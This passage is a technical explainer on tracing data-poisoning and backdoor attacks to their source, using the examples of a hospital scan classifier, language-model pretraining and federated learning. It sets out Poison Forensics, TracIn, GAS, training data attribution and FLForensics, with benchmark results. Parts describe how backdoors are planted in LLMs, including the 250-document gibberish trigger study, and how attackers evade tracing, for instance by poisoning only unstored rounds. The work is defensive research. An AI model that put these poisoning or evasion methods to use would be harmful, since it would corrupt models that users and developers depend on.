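| Scan | Features | Prediction | Gradient for "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, healthy | (1, 0, 0) | healthy | (0.45, 0, 0) |
| Honest, diseased | (0, 1, 0) | diseased | (0, −0.45, 0) |
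| Poisoned | (0, 1, 1) | healthy | (0, 0.45, 0.45) |

The method next splits these points into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Suppose there are 10,000 clean healthy scans, 9,600 clean diseased scans and 400 poisoned scans. The poisoned points are closer to the healthy points (a distance of 0.78) than to the diseased ones (1.01), so k-means groups them with the healthy scans.

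Now the operator unlearns the diseased cluster. Starting from the deployed model, more training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\ell(x,\mathrm{NULL};w)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell(x,y;w).$$

The first sum pushes the model to unlearn the cluster, and the second keeps it accurate on everything else. Unlearning takes less compute than retraining from scratch and avoids random differences between training runs. If unlearning the 9,600 diseased scans does not raise the loss on the radiologist's scan, they are cleared. Unlearning the other cluster does raise the loss, so its 10,400 scans remain suspect. A second round splits them into the 10,000 healthy scans, which pass the test, and the 400 poisoned ones, which fail. The process stops when it can no longer divide the remaining data or clear any part of it.

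Every test compares against the original model and the full training data, including scans already cleared in earlier rounds. Real data takes more rounds than this toy case. The simple backdoor on CIFAR-10 took 3.2 rounds on average, and a clean-label attack on the same data took 10.7, because its poisoned examples fell between clusters of unpoisoned ones.

### How well group removal works

Shan and colleagues tested the method on six attacks, three with false labels and three with clean labels. They paired these with different datasets to make nine attack tasks, each with 1,000 misclassification events. For the false-label attacks on images, for example, they built ten versions with different target labels and picked 100 successful attack inputs from each.

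| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: fixed patch, false labels | CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet | ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan: optimised patch, false labels | VGGFace, 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor: real eyeglasses, false labels | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
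| Bullseye Polytope: clean labels, no trigger | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew: clean labels, no trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor: clean labels | 600,000 program files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These times are for one machine with a single graphics card. Clustering is most of the work on the largest dataset, and spreading it over five machines cut the time from 209 minutes to about 50.

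Most of the poison that the method missed seems to have been ineffective. When the researchers left out the missed eyeglasses pictures and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned pictures at random. Missing ineffective poison matters little for repairing the model, but it could let the supplier of that poison escape notice.

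Other tools did much worse in the same study. Influence functions, the classical way to score single examples, reached less than 69% precision and recall on the CIFAR-10 backdoor. On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. Spectral Signatures, a defence that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal representations, found the patch backdoors with more than 93% precision, but its precision on the malware was only 2.1%. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger from the model, recovered nothing for the eyeglasses or the malware.

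The method also gives a first indication of whether poison caused the error. An ordinary mistake or an evasion attack depends on the fine details of the whole trained model, so unlearning either cluster of the data should disturb it. If the first round can clear neither cluster, the investigator concludes that the event was not poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on ordinary errors and on 100 inputs from each of four evasion attacks on each of five datasets, and the method never mistook any of them for poisoning.

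#### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who expects this kind of investigation can try to make the clustering fail. Shan and colleagues gave their simulated attackers full knowledge of the training data, the training settings and the traceback method, and let them alter their poison accordingly.

In one tactic, the attacker moved the poison's gradients closer to those of honest data. On the face recogniser, cutting the distance by three quarters reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while precision stayed at 95.9%. In another tactic, the attacker added harmless "helper" pictures to fill the gap between poison and honest data. With 10,000 of them, the attack worked only 21% of the time, and precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. (The paper's overview gives the largest drop as less than 4%, which doesn't match this result.) Attempts to split the poison into two distant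 clusters stalled, apparently because examples with the same trigger and purpose have similar gradients. Putting two different triggers into one attack input failed for much the same reason. Even when the attacker poisoned half of the training data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

So attackers in these tests could evade the method only by accepting a major drawback. But the method's designers also designed the attacks on it, and outsiders with more to gain may be more inventive. The tests also left out attackers who try to get an innocent supplier blamed. *PIFC-CLD*, published by Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues in February 2026, describes a more recent method that traces clean-label image attacks by clustering features and measuring distances between them.

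### Scoring examples one at a time

Influence functions come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. They estimate how the loss on one input would change if the operator left out a single training example and retrained. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, write it, the influence of training example $z_i$ on the event $z_a=(x_a,y_a)$ is approximately

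$$I(z_i,z_a)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z_a;w)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;w),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a classifier with 11 million parameters, $H$ has 121 trillion entries, so practical versions have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither holds for a neural network.

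Leaving out one example is a poor test for poison in any case. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one of several near-copies from the training data is likely to change nothing, even though together the copies matter a great deal. Hospital 3's 400 poisoned scans are near-copies in this sense.

#### TracIn

Garima and colleagues therefore ask what each example did during training, rather than what would happen without it. Suppose training uses one example at a time. If step $t$ uses example $z$ and the loss on the event falls from $\ell(z_a;w_t)$ to $\ell(z_a;w_{t+1})$, they credit the whole drop to $z$. The credits from all steps add up to exactly the total drop in the event's loss over training.

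The trouble is that nobody knows the event at training time. But each step is small, so a straight-line approximation works well:

$$\ell(z_a;w_{t+1})\approx\ell(z_a;w_t)+\nabla\ell(z_a;w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

Gradient descent makes the step $w_{t+1}-w_t=-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z;w_t)$. Substituting this gives

$$\ell(z_a;w_t)-\ell(z_a;w_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_a;w_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;w_t).$$

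The drop is large when the two gradients point the same way, meaning that learning from $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. On a small network for handwritten digits, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss.

Operators do not keep the model from every step, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses stored checkpoints $w_{t_1},\dots,w_{t_k}$ and asks what each example would have contributed at each of them:

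$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z_a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z;w_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell(z_a;w_{t_i}).$$

Garima and colleagues call an example a proponent if its score is positive, meaning it lowered the loss on the event, and an opponent if its score is negative. Since $y_a$ is the wrong label, the suspects are the strongest proponents. If an investigator used the correct label by mistake, the poison would be among the strongest opponents instead. Scoring the hospitals' 20,000 scans at 30 checkpoints takes 600,000 gradient computations, about as much work as 30 passes through the training data.

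#### A worked example with two parameters

A tiny example classifier has only two inputs, signs of disease ($d$) and the white square ($s$). It computes the probability of "healthy" as $p=\sigma(w_1d+w_2s)$, where $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$ turns any number into a probability. Its gradient for a scan is $(p-y)\cdot(d,s)$, with $y=1$ if the label is "healthy" and 0 if it is "diseased".

The operator has two checkpoints, $w=(-1,2)$ and later $w=(-3,6)$. In both, disease lowers the probability of "healthy" and the square raises it. The radiologist's scan has $d=1$ and $s=1$, and the wrong label is $y_a=1$. The model gives that label a probability of 0.73 at the first checkpoint and 0.95 at the second, so the event's gradients are (−0.27, −0.27) and (−0.05, −0.05).

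Now take three training scans. One is poisoned. One is an honest oddity, a healthy patient whose old scar looks like disease. The third is an ordinary diseased scan with the correct label. With all learning rates set to 1, their scores are:

| Training scan | Gradient, first checkpoint | Gradient, second checkpoint | TracInCP | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: $d=1$, $s=1$, "healthy" | (−0.27, −0.27) | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.15 | 2.00 |
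| Scar: $d=1$, $s=0$, "healthy" | (−0.73, 0) | (−0.95, 0) | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary: $d=1$, $s=0$, "diseased" | (0.27, 0) | (0.05, 0) | −0.07 | −1.41 |

TracInCP ranks the scan with the scar above the poisoned scan. The model has already learned the poisoned scan well, so that scan's gradient is tiny. The model still fits the scan with the scar poorly, so that gradient is large, and it points partly in the same direction. Including a checkpoint from the very start of training, with $w=(0,0)$, would correct the ranking. It would add 0.50 to the poisoned scan's score and 0.25 to the other scan's, for totals of 0.65 and 0.49. In the experiments by Garima and colleagues, a single checkpoint from the middle of training also approximated the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did.

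#### GAS

The last column of the table shows a different remedy, the work of Hammoudeh and Lowd. They noticed that gradient-based scores favour examples with high loss and call this the low-loss penalty, since it makes examples that the model predicts confidently look unimportant. Poison often belongs to this group because a trigger is easy to learn. Their method, gradient aggregated similarity or GAS, divides each gradient by its length, so only its direction counts:

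$$\mathrm{GAS}(z_i,z_a)=\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\cdot\frac{\nabla\ell(z_i;w_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z_a;w_t)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z_i;w_t)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z_a;w_t)\rVert}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of stored checkpoints and $b$ is the batch size. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

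Hammoudeh and Lowd showed the problem with a task that should have been easy. They mixed 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", into 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, and asked which training images made the model classify a new zero as an airplane. None of the four established scores they tried consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential images. Influence functions even ranked frogs highest. The correction improved all the scores, and GAS did best.

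For four published attacks, the researchers repeatedly removed the examples with extreme GAS scores and retrained the model until the error was gone. In one test, an attacker had hidden 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,000 film-review snippets used to train a language model with 125 million parameters. The procedure removed 99.6% of the poison and only 0.02% of the clean data, or about 13 sentences, so roughly one in five of the removed sentences was clean. For a clean-label image attack, it removed 65.1% of the poison. The procedure stops as soon as the error disappears, so it can leave some poisoned examples behind. That is sensible for repair, but an investigator who wants to identify everyone involved would have to continue further down the list.

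An attacker can also design poison to get a low GAS score. When Hammoudeh and Lowd did this for the clean-label attack, the quality of the ranking (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They expect the method to work less well if there are very few poisoned examples, if poison makes up around 10% of the data and so no longer stands out, or if poison is no more influential than clean data. Poison Forensics worked even with large amounts of poison, and it returns a definite set, whereas GAS returns a ranking that needs a cut-off. However, GAS can also be used to look for targeted inputs before anyone complains. These inputs tend to have an unusual number of extremely influential training examples, so the hospitals could screen other suspicious scans for the same pattern.

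### Language models: 250 documents among billions

All these experiments are small by 2026 standards. The largest dataset had 2.6 million images, while developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The study of 250 tampered documents that Anand reports, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the search gets harder as models grow.

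Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of example conversations.

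The study trained no models on trillions of tokens, so the claim that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough at that scale is an extrapolation. If it holds, those 250 would be among about six billion documents of similar length in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The precision and recall of Poison Forensics on ImageNet imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean images, which was harmless because one image in ten was poisoned. In the large corpus, the same rate would flag about six million clean documents alongside the 250 poisoned ones. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 24 million.

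But an investigator can start with an incomplete list of poisoned documents. If a few of them appear near the top of a ranking, the investigator can read them, spot the trigger phrase and search the whole corpus for it. Influence scores are therefore more promising for language models than the arithmetic suggests, provided they are practical to compute and the ranking is good.

#### Cost

Research on this is called training data attribution, and it has mostly aimed at compressing gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each example's gradient in two steps. It first multiplies the gradient by random matrices, which shrinks it but roughly preserves the dot products that the scores depend on. It then stores the resulting table of numbers as the product of two short lists. For a 32-by-32 table, this means storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

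They used this method to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. The most compact version of the index took up about 360 gigabytes, and answering 1,000 queries took less than four minutes. If storage and query time grew in proportion to the number of documents, an index of six billion documents would take up about 570 terabytes and answering 1,000 queries would take about four days, which a large developer could manage.

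Building the index takes the most computation because the developer has to compute a gradient for every document. For a whole pretraining corpus, this takes about as much computation as training the model on it once more. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data and left pretraining to future work. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids the extra pass by keeping a compressed form of the gradients that training computes anyway, together with the name of the file each example came from. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, can likewise store gradients during an ordinary training run, so an investigator can later try several scoring methods without the model.

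Other shortcuts reduce the work per document. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and skip the Hessian. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reverses the unlearning idea. It trains one copy of the model towards the output under investigation and another away from it, then looks for training examples whose loss differs between the two. This method doesn't need a separate gradient for each example.

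#### Accuracy

Even the best scores agree only loosely with the actual effect of removing data. Li and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1,024 training examples, removing 50 of them one at a time and retraining with 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between their scores and the measured effects was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

In a real corpus, nobody knows which training examples caused a given output, so most tests plant examples to look for. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixes small sets of poisoned examples, including backdoors, into clean instructions for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead plants invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varies one condition at a time. Its results suggest that 250 documents with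 the same message would be harder to trace than a single document. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK, a widely used method, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents were among its top 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more carefully, fell from 70% to 45%.

The cause is similar to the low-loss penalty that Hammoudeh and Lowd described. By the end of training, the model assigns a probability $p$ near 1 to the few tokens that carry the fact. Yu and colleagues show that the usual cross-entropy loss multiplies such a token's gradient by $1-p$, which reduces it to a hundredth at $p=0.99$. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes what remains with gradients from irrelevant words. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, whose gradient lacks this factor, and averaged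 only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, recall for a plain gradient comparison rose from 1% to 100%.

BM25, a much older search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, also did well throughout because the invented names in the queries matched those in the right documents. The trigger phrase in the attack by Souly and colleagues might likewise identify the poisoned documents. An investigator who has the prompt that set off the gibberish could start with an ordinary text search and turn to gradient-based methods only if it finds nothing.

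Harmful data need not resemble its effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure program code sometimes begin to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of such harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in one model and 60.4% in another, where guessing would give 50%. The gradients therefore show a link between texts that have nothing in common, but the link is too weak to pick out a few documents. Even at 86.5%, a harmful example among a million clean ones would rank, on average, behind about 135,000 of them, if it were as hard to tell apart from those as from secure code.

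The methods also measure different things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing the results, or by reporting every method they tried.

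A more basic difficulty is that a poisoned document can look harmless when tested alone, because the backdoor may depend on clean examples elsewhere in the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, and the models sometimes failed to learn the backdoor. When the researchers added clean examples with the same task and format, the same poison worked reliably. Apparently, the model learns normal behaviour from the clean examples and can then link the different behaviour to the trigger. This result also conflicts with an assumption in Poison Forensics, that removing clean data does not weaken an attack. If a cluster contained the clean examples that the backdoor depended on, unlearning that cluster could raise the loss on the event, and the method would keep clean data in its set of suspected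 examples.

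## Federated training with visible updates: tracing an error to clients

If the server in plain federated training keeps some of the clients' updates, an investigator can score clients much as TracIn scores training examples, by how far each one pushed the model towards the wrong answer. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, does this for targeted attacks. It needs only the misclassification event and the models and updates from selected rounds.

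### Scoring the clients

Over $R$ rounds of training, the loss on the event $(x_a,y_a)$ falls from $\ell(x_a,y_a;w_0)$ to $\ell(x_a,y_a;w_R)$ as the model learns to make the error. Applying TracIn's straight-line approximation to each round and adding up the rounds, so that the losses in between cancel, gives

$$\ell(x_a,y_a;w_0)-\ell(x_a,y_a;w_R)\approx-\sum_{t=0}^{R-1}\nabla\ell(x_a,y_a;w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

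This splits the total drop into one term per round. To divide a round among the clients, FLForensics treats each update as if the server had used it alone, so $w_{t+1}-w_t$ becomes $\alpha_t\,g_t^{(i)}$. Client $i$'s score is then

$$s_i=-\sum_{t\in\Omega,\ i\in C_t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x_a,y_a;w_t)\cdot g_t^{(i)},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of stored rounds and $C_t$ the set of clients that took part in round $t$. A positive score means that the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

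In their experiments, Jia and colleagues also scaled every update to length 1 before computing the scores, so the scores reflect an update's direction but not its size. Hospital 3 would get the same score whether or not it multiplied its update by five.

### Honest clients with high scores

An honest client can also get a high score. Suppose hospital 1 runs a screening programme, so nearly all its patients are healthy. Training on their scans makes the model more likely to call any scan healthy, including the one the radiologist reported.

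To separate such clients from malicious ones, FLForensics computes a second score, $s'_i$, with the same formula and label but an input that the attacker did not target. The hospitals could use a healthy patient's scan without a white square. Hospital 1's updates make "healthy" more likely for this scan too, so both its scores are high. Hospital 3's updates mainly affect scans with a square, so only its first score is high.

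To illustrate this, we can add a parameter $b$ to the tiny classifier from the centralized example, representing a baseline tendency to predict "healthy". The probability of "healthy" is then $\sigma(b+w_1d+w_2s)$, where $d$ stands for signs of disease and $s$ for the square. At one stored round, the parameters $(b,w_1,w_2)$ are (1, −3, 2). The radiologist's scan has $d=1$ and $s=1$, so the model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.5, and the gradient is −0.5 for each parameter. With a learning rate of 1, a hospital's first score is therefore half the sum of the three numbers in its update. For a healthy scan without a square, $d$ and $s$ are both 0, so only $b$ has a nonzero gradient, and the second score is 0.27 times the change in $b$.

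| Hospital | Update to $(b,w_1,w_2)$ | First score | Second score | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mostly healthy patients | (0.20, −0.05, 0) | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.72 |
| 3, poisoned | (0, −0.02, 0.10) | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4 and 5, each | (−0.02, −0.04, 0) | −0.030 | −0.005 | not used |

On the first score alone, hospital 1 looks more suspect than hospital 3. Scaling the updates to length 1 changes these two scores to 0.36 and 0.39, which are nearly equal. The ratio in the last column clearly distinguishes the two hospitals.

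A server may not have a real scan to use as the second input, so Jia and colleagues used random noise by default. Real inputs gave similar results, with slightly fewer false accusations on the only text dataset.

### From scores to accusations

With 100 clients, there are 100 points, and client $i$'s point has coordinates $s_i$ and $s'_i$. FLForensics first divides each coordinate by its range across all clients, so that the coordinate with larger numbers doesn't dominate the distances between points. It then groups the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions, determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves stray points as outliers.

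FLForensics treats clusters with a positive average first score as suspects. For each suspect cluster, it divides the sum of the second scores by the sum of the first scores. It then computes the same ratio for all suspect clusters pooled together, and flags as malicious every suspect cluster whose own ratio is no higher than the pooled one. If hospitals 1 and 3 were each a cluster, the pooled ratio would be (0.054 + 0) / (0.075 + 0.040), or 0.47. FLForensics would flag hospital 3, whose ratio is 0, but not hospital 1, whose ratio is 0.72.

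This threshold needs no tuning, but investigators who follow the rule will always accuse at least one suspect cluster. The pooled ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster must be at or below it. Suppose hospital 3 had been honest and the radiologist had found an ordinary mistake. Hospital 1 might then be the only suspect, its ratio would equal the threshold, and investigators would accuse it. They therefore have to establish separately that poisoning caused the error, and the same pair of scores can help with that.

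The rule for outliers compares an outlier's ratio with the threshold without checking that the first score is positive. An honest outlier that pushed against the error, with a first score of −0.02 and a second of 0.03, has a ratio of −1.5 and would normally be accused. An investigator can avoid this by clearing all outliers with negative first scores.

Five hospitals are also too few for the standard settings, which require at least seven clients in a cluster. For a dataset with 40 clients, eight of them malicious, Jia and colleagues entered every client twice to make the clustering work. With five hospitals, comparing the scores directly would be simpler.

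### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues prove two results that support the method. Malicious clients, and honest clients with many examples of the target label, have first scores at least as high as those of other honest clients. And the gap $s'_i-s_i$ is never larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- In every stored round, a malicious client's update alone would leave the loss on the event no higher than an honest client's update would, and the loss on the second input no lower.
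- The loss changes in a straight line over the distance of one update.
- An honest client with many examples of the target label lowers the loss on the event at least as much as other honest clients do. (Only the comparison between honest clients needs this.)
- All clients take part in every stored round.
- The second input is a real one with the target label.

The first assumption, that malicious updates have the expected effect in each round, is close to the conclusion, since the proofs mostly add up the rounds. An attacker who behaves honestly in some rounds violates this assumption. Full participation is realistic for five hospitals but not for phones. The default experiments use random noise, which violates the last assumption, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice.

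The step from differences to ratios also has a small gap. The paper concludes that if both clients have positive first scores, the malicious one has the lower ratio, but this can fail when both second scores are negative. For example, a malicious client with scores of 10 and −1 has a ratio of −0.1, while an honest client with scores of 1 and −0.9 has a lower ratio of −0.9, even though the pair satisfies the inequalities the theorems establish.

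### Results

The experiments used 100 clients on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes) and Sentiment140 (tweets). A fifth dataset, ImageNet-Fruits, had 40 clients. In each case, 20% of the clients were malicious and attacked in every round. Training ran for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, and the server stored every tenth round.

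The researchers tried three attacks. In the scaling attack, malicious clients add copies of their training examples with a trigger and a false label, and can then multiply the update. With the default multiplier of 1, this is plain data poisoning. The "a little is enough" (ALIE) attack uses the same data but computes the update by solving an optimisation problem. The edge attack adds unusual examples with false labels, such as the unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers, and uses no trigger.

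The table gives the share of clients that FLForensics classified correctly, next to the results of FLDetector, which looks for malicious clients during training.

| Dataset | FLForensics: scaling | ALIE | Edge | FLDetector: scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
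| Sentiment140 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

FLForensics made no errors in 11 of the 15 tests. Across all 15, it accused 6 of 1,056 honest clients and missed 3 of 264 malicious ones. These results are excellent, but the researchers used only one randomly chosen misclassified input per dataset, whereas Shan and colleagues used 1,000 events per attack task.

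The second score accounts for much of the success. With the first score alone, the method wrongly flagged between 10% and 16% of honest clients as malicious in 13 of the 15 tests. On CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack, it flagged ten of the 80 honest clients. The group that received half of all images with the target label also had ten clients, so these were probably the same clients. Methods for centralized training also did worse, even though Jia and colleagues gave them access to the clients' data. Poison Forensics classified between 60% and 100% of clients correctly, and a version of GAS between 48% and 99%.

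FLForensics also remained effective when the researchers varied the conditions on CIFAR-10. With 40% of clients malicious, it missed 5% of them and flagged no honest clients. It missed 15% when the clients' data differed more strongly. Multipliers from 0.5 to 40 made no difference, as expected, since the method scales all updates to the same length. In a clean-label attack, it found all 20 malicious clients but also flagged five honest ones.

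FLForensics also worked when the server combined updates using rules more robust than the mean. These rules often failed to stop the attack. With the median, the trigger worked 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 68% under plain averaging. However, a robust rule may discard an update entirely, and FLForensics would still score it as if the server had used it. FLForensics could therefore accuse a client over an update that had no effect on the model.

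#### Storage and participation

Storing 150 rounds for CIFAR-10 took 15.22 gigabytes. This covers about 15,000 updates and models of one megabyte each, because the network is very small. For the hospitals' classifier, with 44 megabytes per update, the same record for 100 clients would take about 670 gigabytes. For a language model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, it would take about 30 terabytes. (The paper's figure for ImageNet-Fruits, 22.2 gigabytes, seems too low, since 4,100 complete copies of the ResNet-50 network take nearly 400.)

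Storing fewer rounds may be enough. With 50 stored rounds, the CIFAR-10 result was still perfect, and with ten the method found all the malicious clients but wrongly flagged three honest ones.

The results were also perfect when the server selected only 10% of clients per round. But in that test the server stored all 1,500 rounds, so each client appeared in about 150 of them. Many phones take part only two or three times, which leaves far fewer rounds to add up for each one. If the server stores only every tenth round, most of these phones will not appear in the record.

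### Why the detector did so badly

*FLDetector* (2022) doesn't need a misclassification event and relies on honest clients behaving consistently. *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on another defence, describes how it works. The server predicts each client's update from its previous one and an approximate Hessian. The client's suspicion score is the average distance between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds (ten in *FedSECA*). If a statistical test finds more than one cluster of scores, the server splits the clients into two groups and trusts the one with the lower scores.

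In three of the ALIE tests, FLDetector separated the honest and malicious clients perfectly but reversed the labels, flagging all 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. The malicious updates were apparently more consistent than the honest ones. An investigator who has a misclassification event can avoid this mistake, because the event shows which update direction is harmful.

FLDetector's results vary widely between studies. Under a scaling attack on CIFAR-10, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, found that it classified every client correctly, while Jia and colleagues found that it classified 40% correctly. Both teams used 100 clients, the same type of network and the same skew in the labels, but they differed in the learning rate and the share of malicious clients. When Dou and colleagues tested the detector with no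 attack, it classified 65% of clients correctly and wrongly flagged the rest as malicious.

### Attackers who hold back

An attacker can try to avoid FLForensics by poisoning only some rounds and training honestly in the others. Jia and colleagues let each malicious client decide at random in every round:

| Chance of attacking in a round | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused | How often the trigger works |
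|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 80% | 5% | 0% | 61% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.3% | 55% |
| 20% | 35% | 1.3% | 20% |

They reply that evading the method also makes the attack less effective. The table supports this, but a backdoor that works 20% of the time can still be useful to the attacker. If the attacker alters ten scans and the outcomes are independent, there is an 89% chance that the model gets at least one wrong. The method also misses seven of the 20 malicious clients.

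Spreading the poison thinly over the rounds hides malicious clients better than using a small trigger. When the trigger was a white square of three by three pixels, the attack worked only 14% of the time, yet FLForensics still found every malicious client.

In another test, the malicious clients attacked at regular intervals. When they attacked every two or five rounds, the trigger worked 73% of the time and FLForensics identified them all. When they attacked every ten rounds, the trigger worked only 12% of the time. The method still identified all the malicious clients but also flagged ten honest ones as malicious.

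These regular attacks may have been easier to trace than they seem. The server stored every tenth round, and the attack intervals of 2, 5 and 10 rounds all divide 10, so if the two schedules started together, the clients attacked in every stored round. An attacker who knew the storage schedule could train honestly in every tenth round and attack in the other nine. The stored updates would then contain almost no evidence of the attack, although most of it would remain in place. Jia and colleagues did not test this. A server could make this evasion much harder by choosing at random which rounds to store, after the updates have arrived.

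FLForensics can also accuse honest clients when an attack is very weak. With a two-by-two-pixel trigger that worked in only 0.1% of cases, it missed all 20 malicious clients and accused ten honest ones. Investigators should therefore check how often the suspected trigger works before relying on the scores.

FLForensics fails against untargeted attacks, which cause errors on ordinary inputs. The misclassified input is then the same kind of input as the second one, so comparing the two scores no longer separates malicious clients from honest ones.

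An attacker might also manipulate the scores directly. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single client can increase its measured contribution to a model and shift honest clients' scores without reducing the model's accuracy. Their attack targets scores that reward useful contributions, and they did not test it on FLForensics.

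### The same scores on centralized data

The method can also trace single examples in centralized training. Each training example replaces a client, and its gradient replaces the client's update. The first score is then close to TracInCP, and the second input is the method's main addition to it.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, with some classes much larger than others. They put a trigger into 10% of the images and chose one of the larger classes as the target label. FLForensics correctly classified 99.2% of the images as poisoned or clean, compared with 83.1% for Poison Forensics and 82.8% for the version of GAS. Poison Forensics flagged all the poisoned images but also 18.9% of the clean ones, or about 3,500, so nearly two thirds of the images it flagged were clean. FLForensics flagged about 150 clean images and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones.

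Accuracy was only 82.6% with the first score alone, so the improvement again came from the second input. This result covers one attack on one dataset, but unbalanced data is common in medicine. If 18,000 of the hospitals' 20,000 scans showed healthy patients, a method that confuses poison with ordinary examples of the target label would flag many clean scans as suspicious.

### Neuron provenance

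The server can get by with much less storage if it examines only one round. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, use the fact that federated averaging makes every weight in the global model a weighted mean of the clients' weights. A neuron multiplies its inputs $z$ by its weights and adds up the results, so its sum splits exactly into one part per client:

$$w\cdot z=\sum_{k} p_k\,(w_k\cdot z)$$

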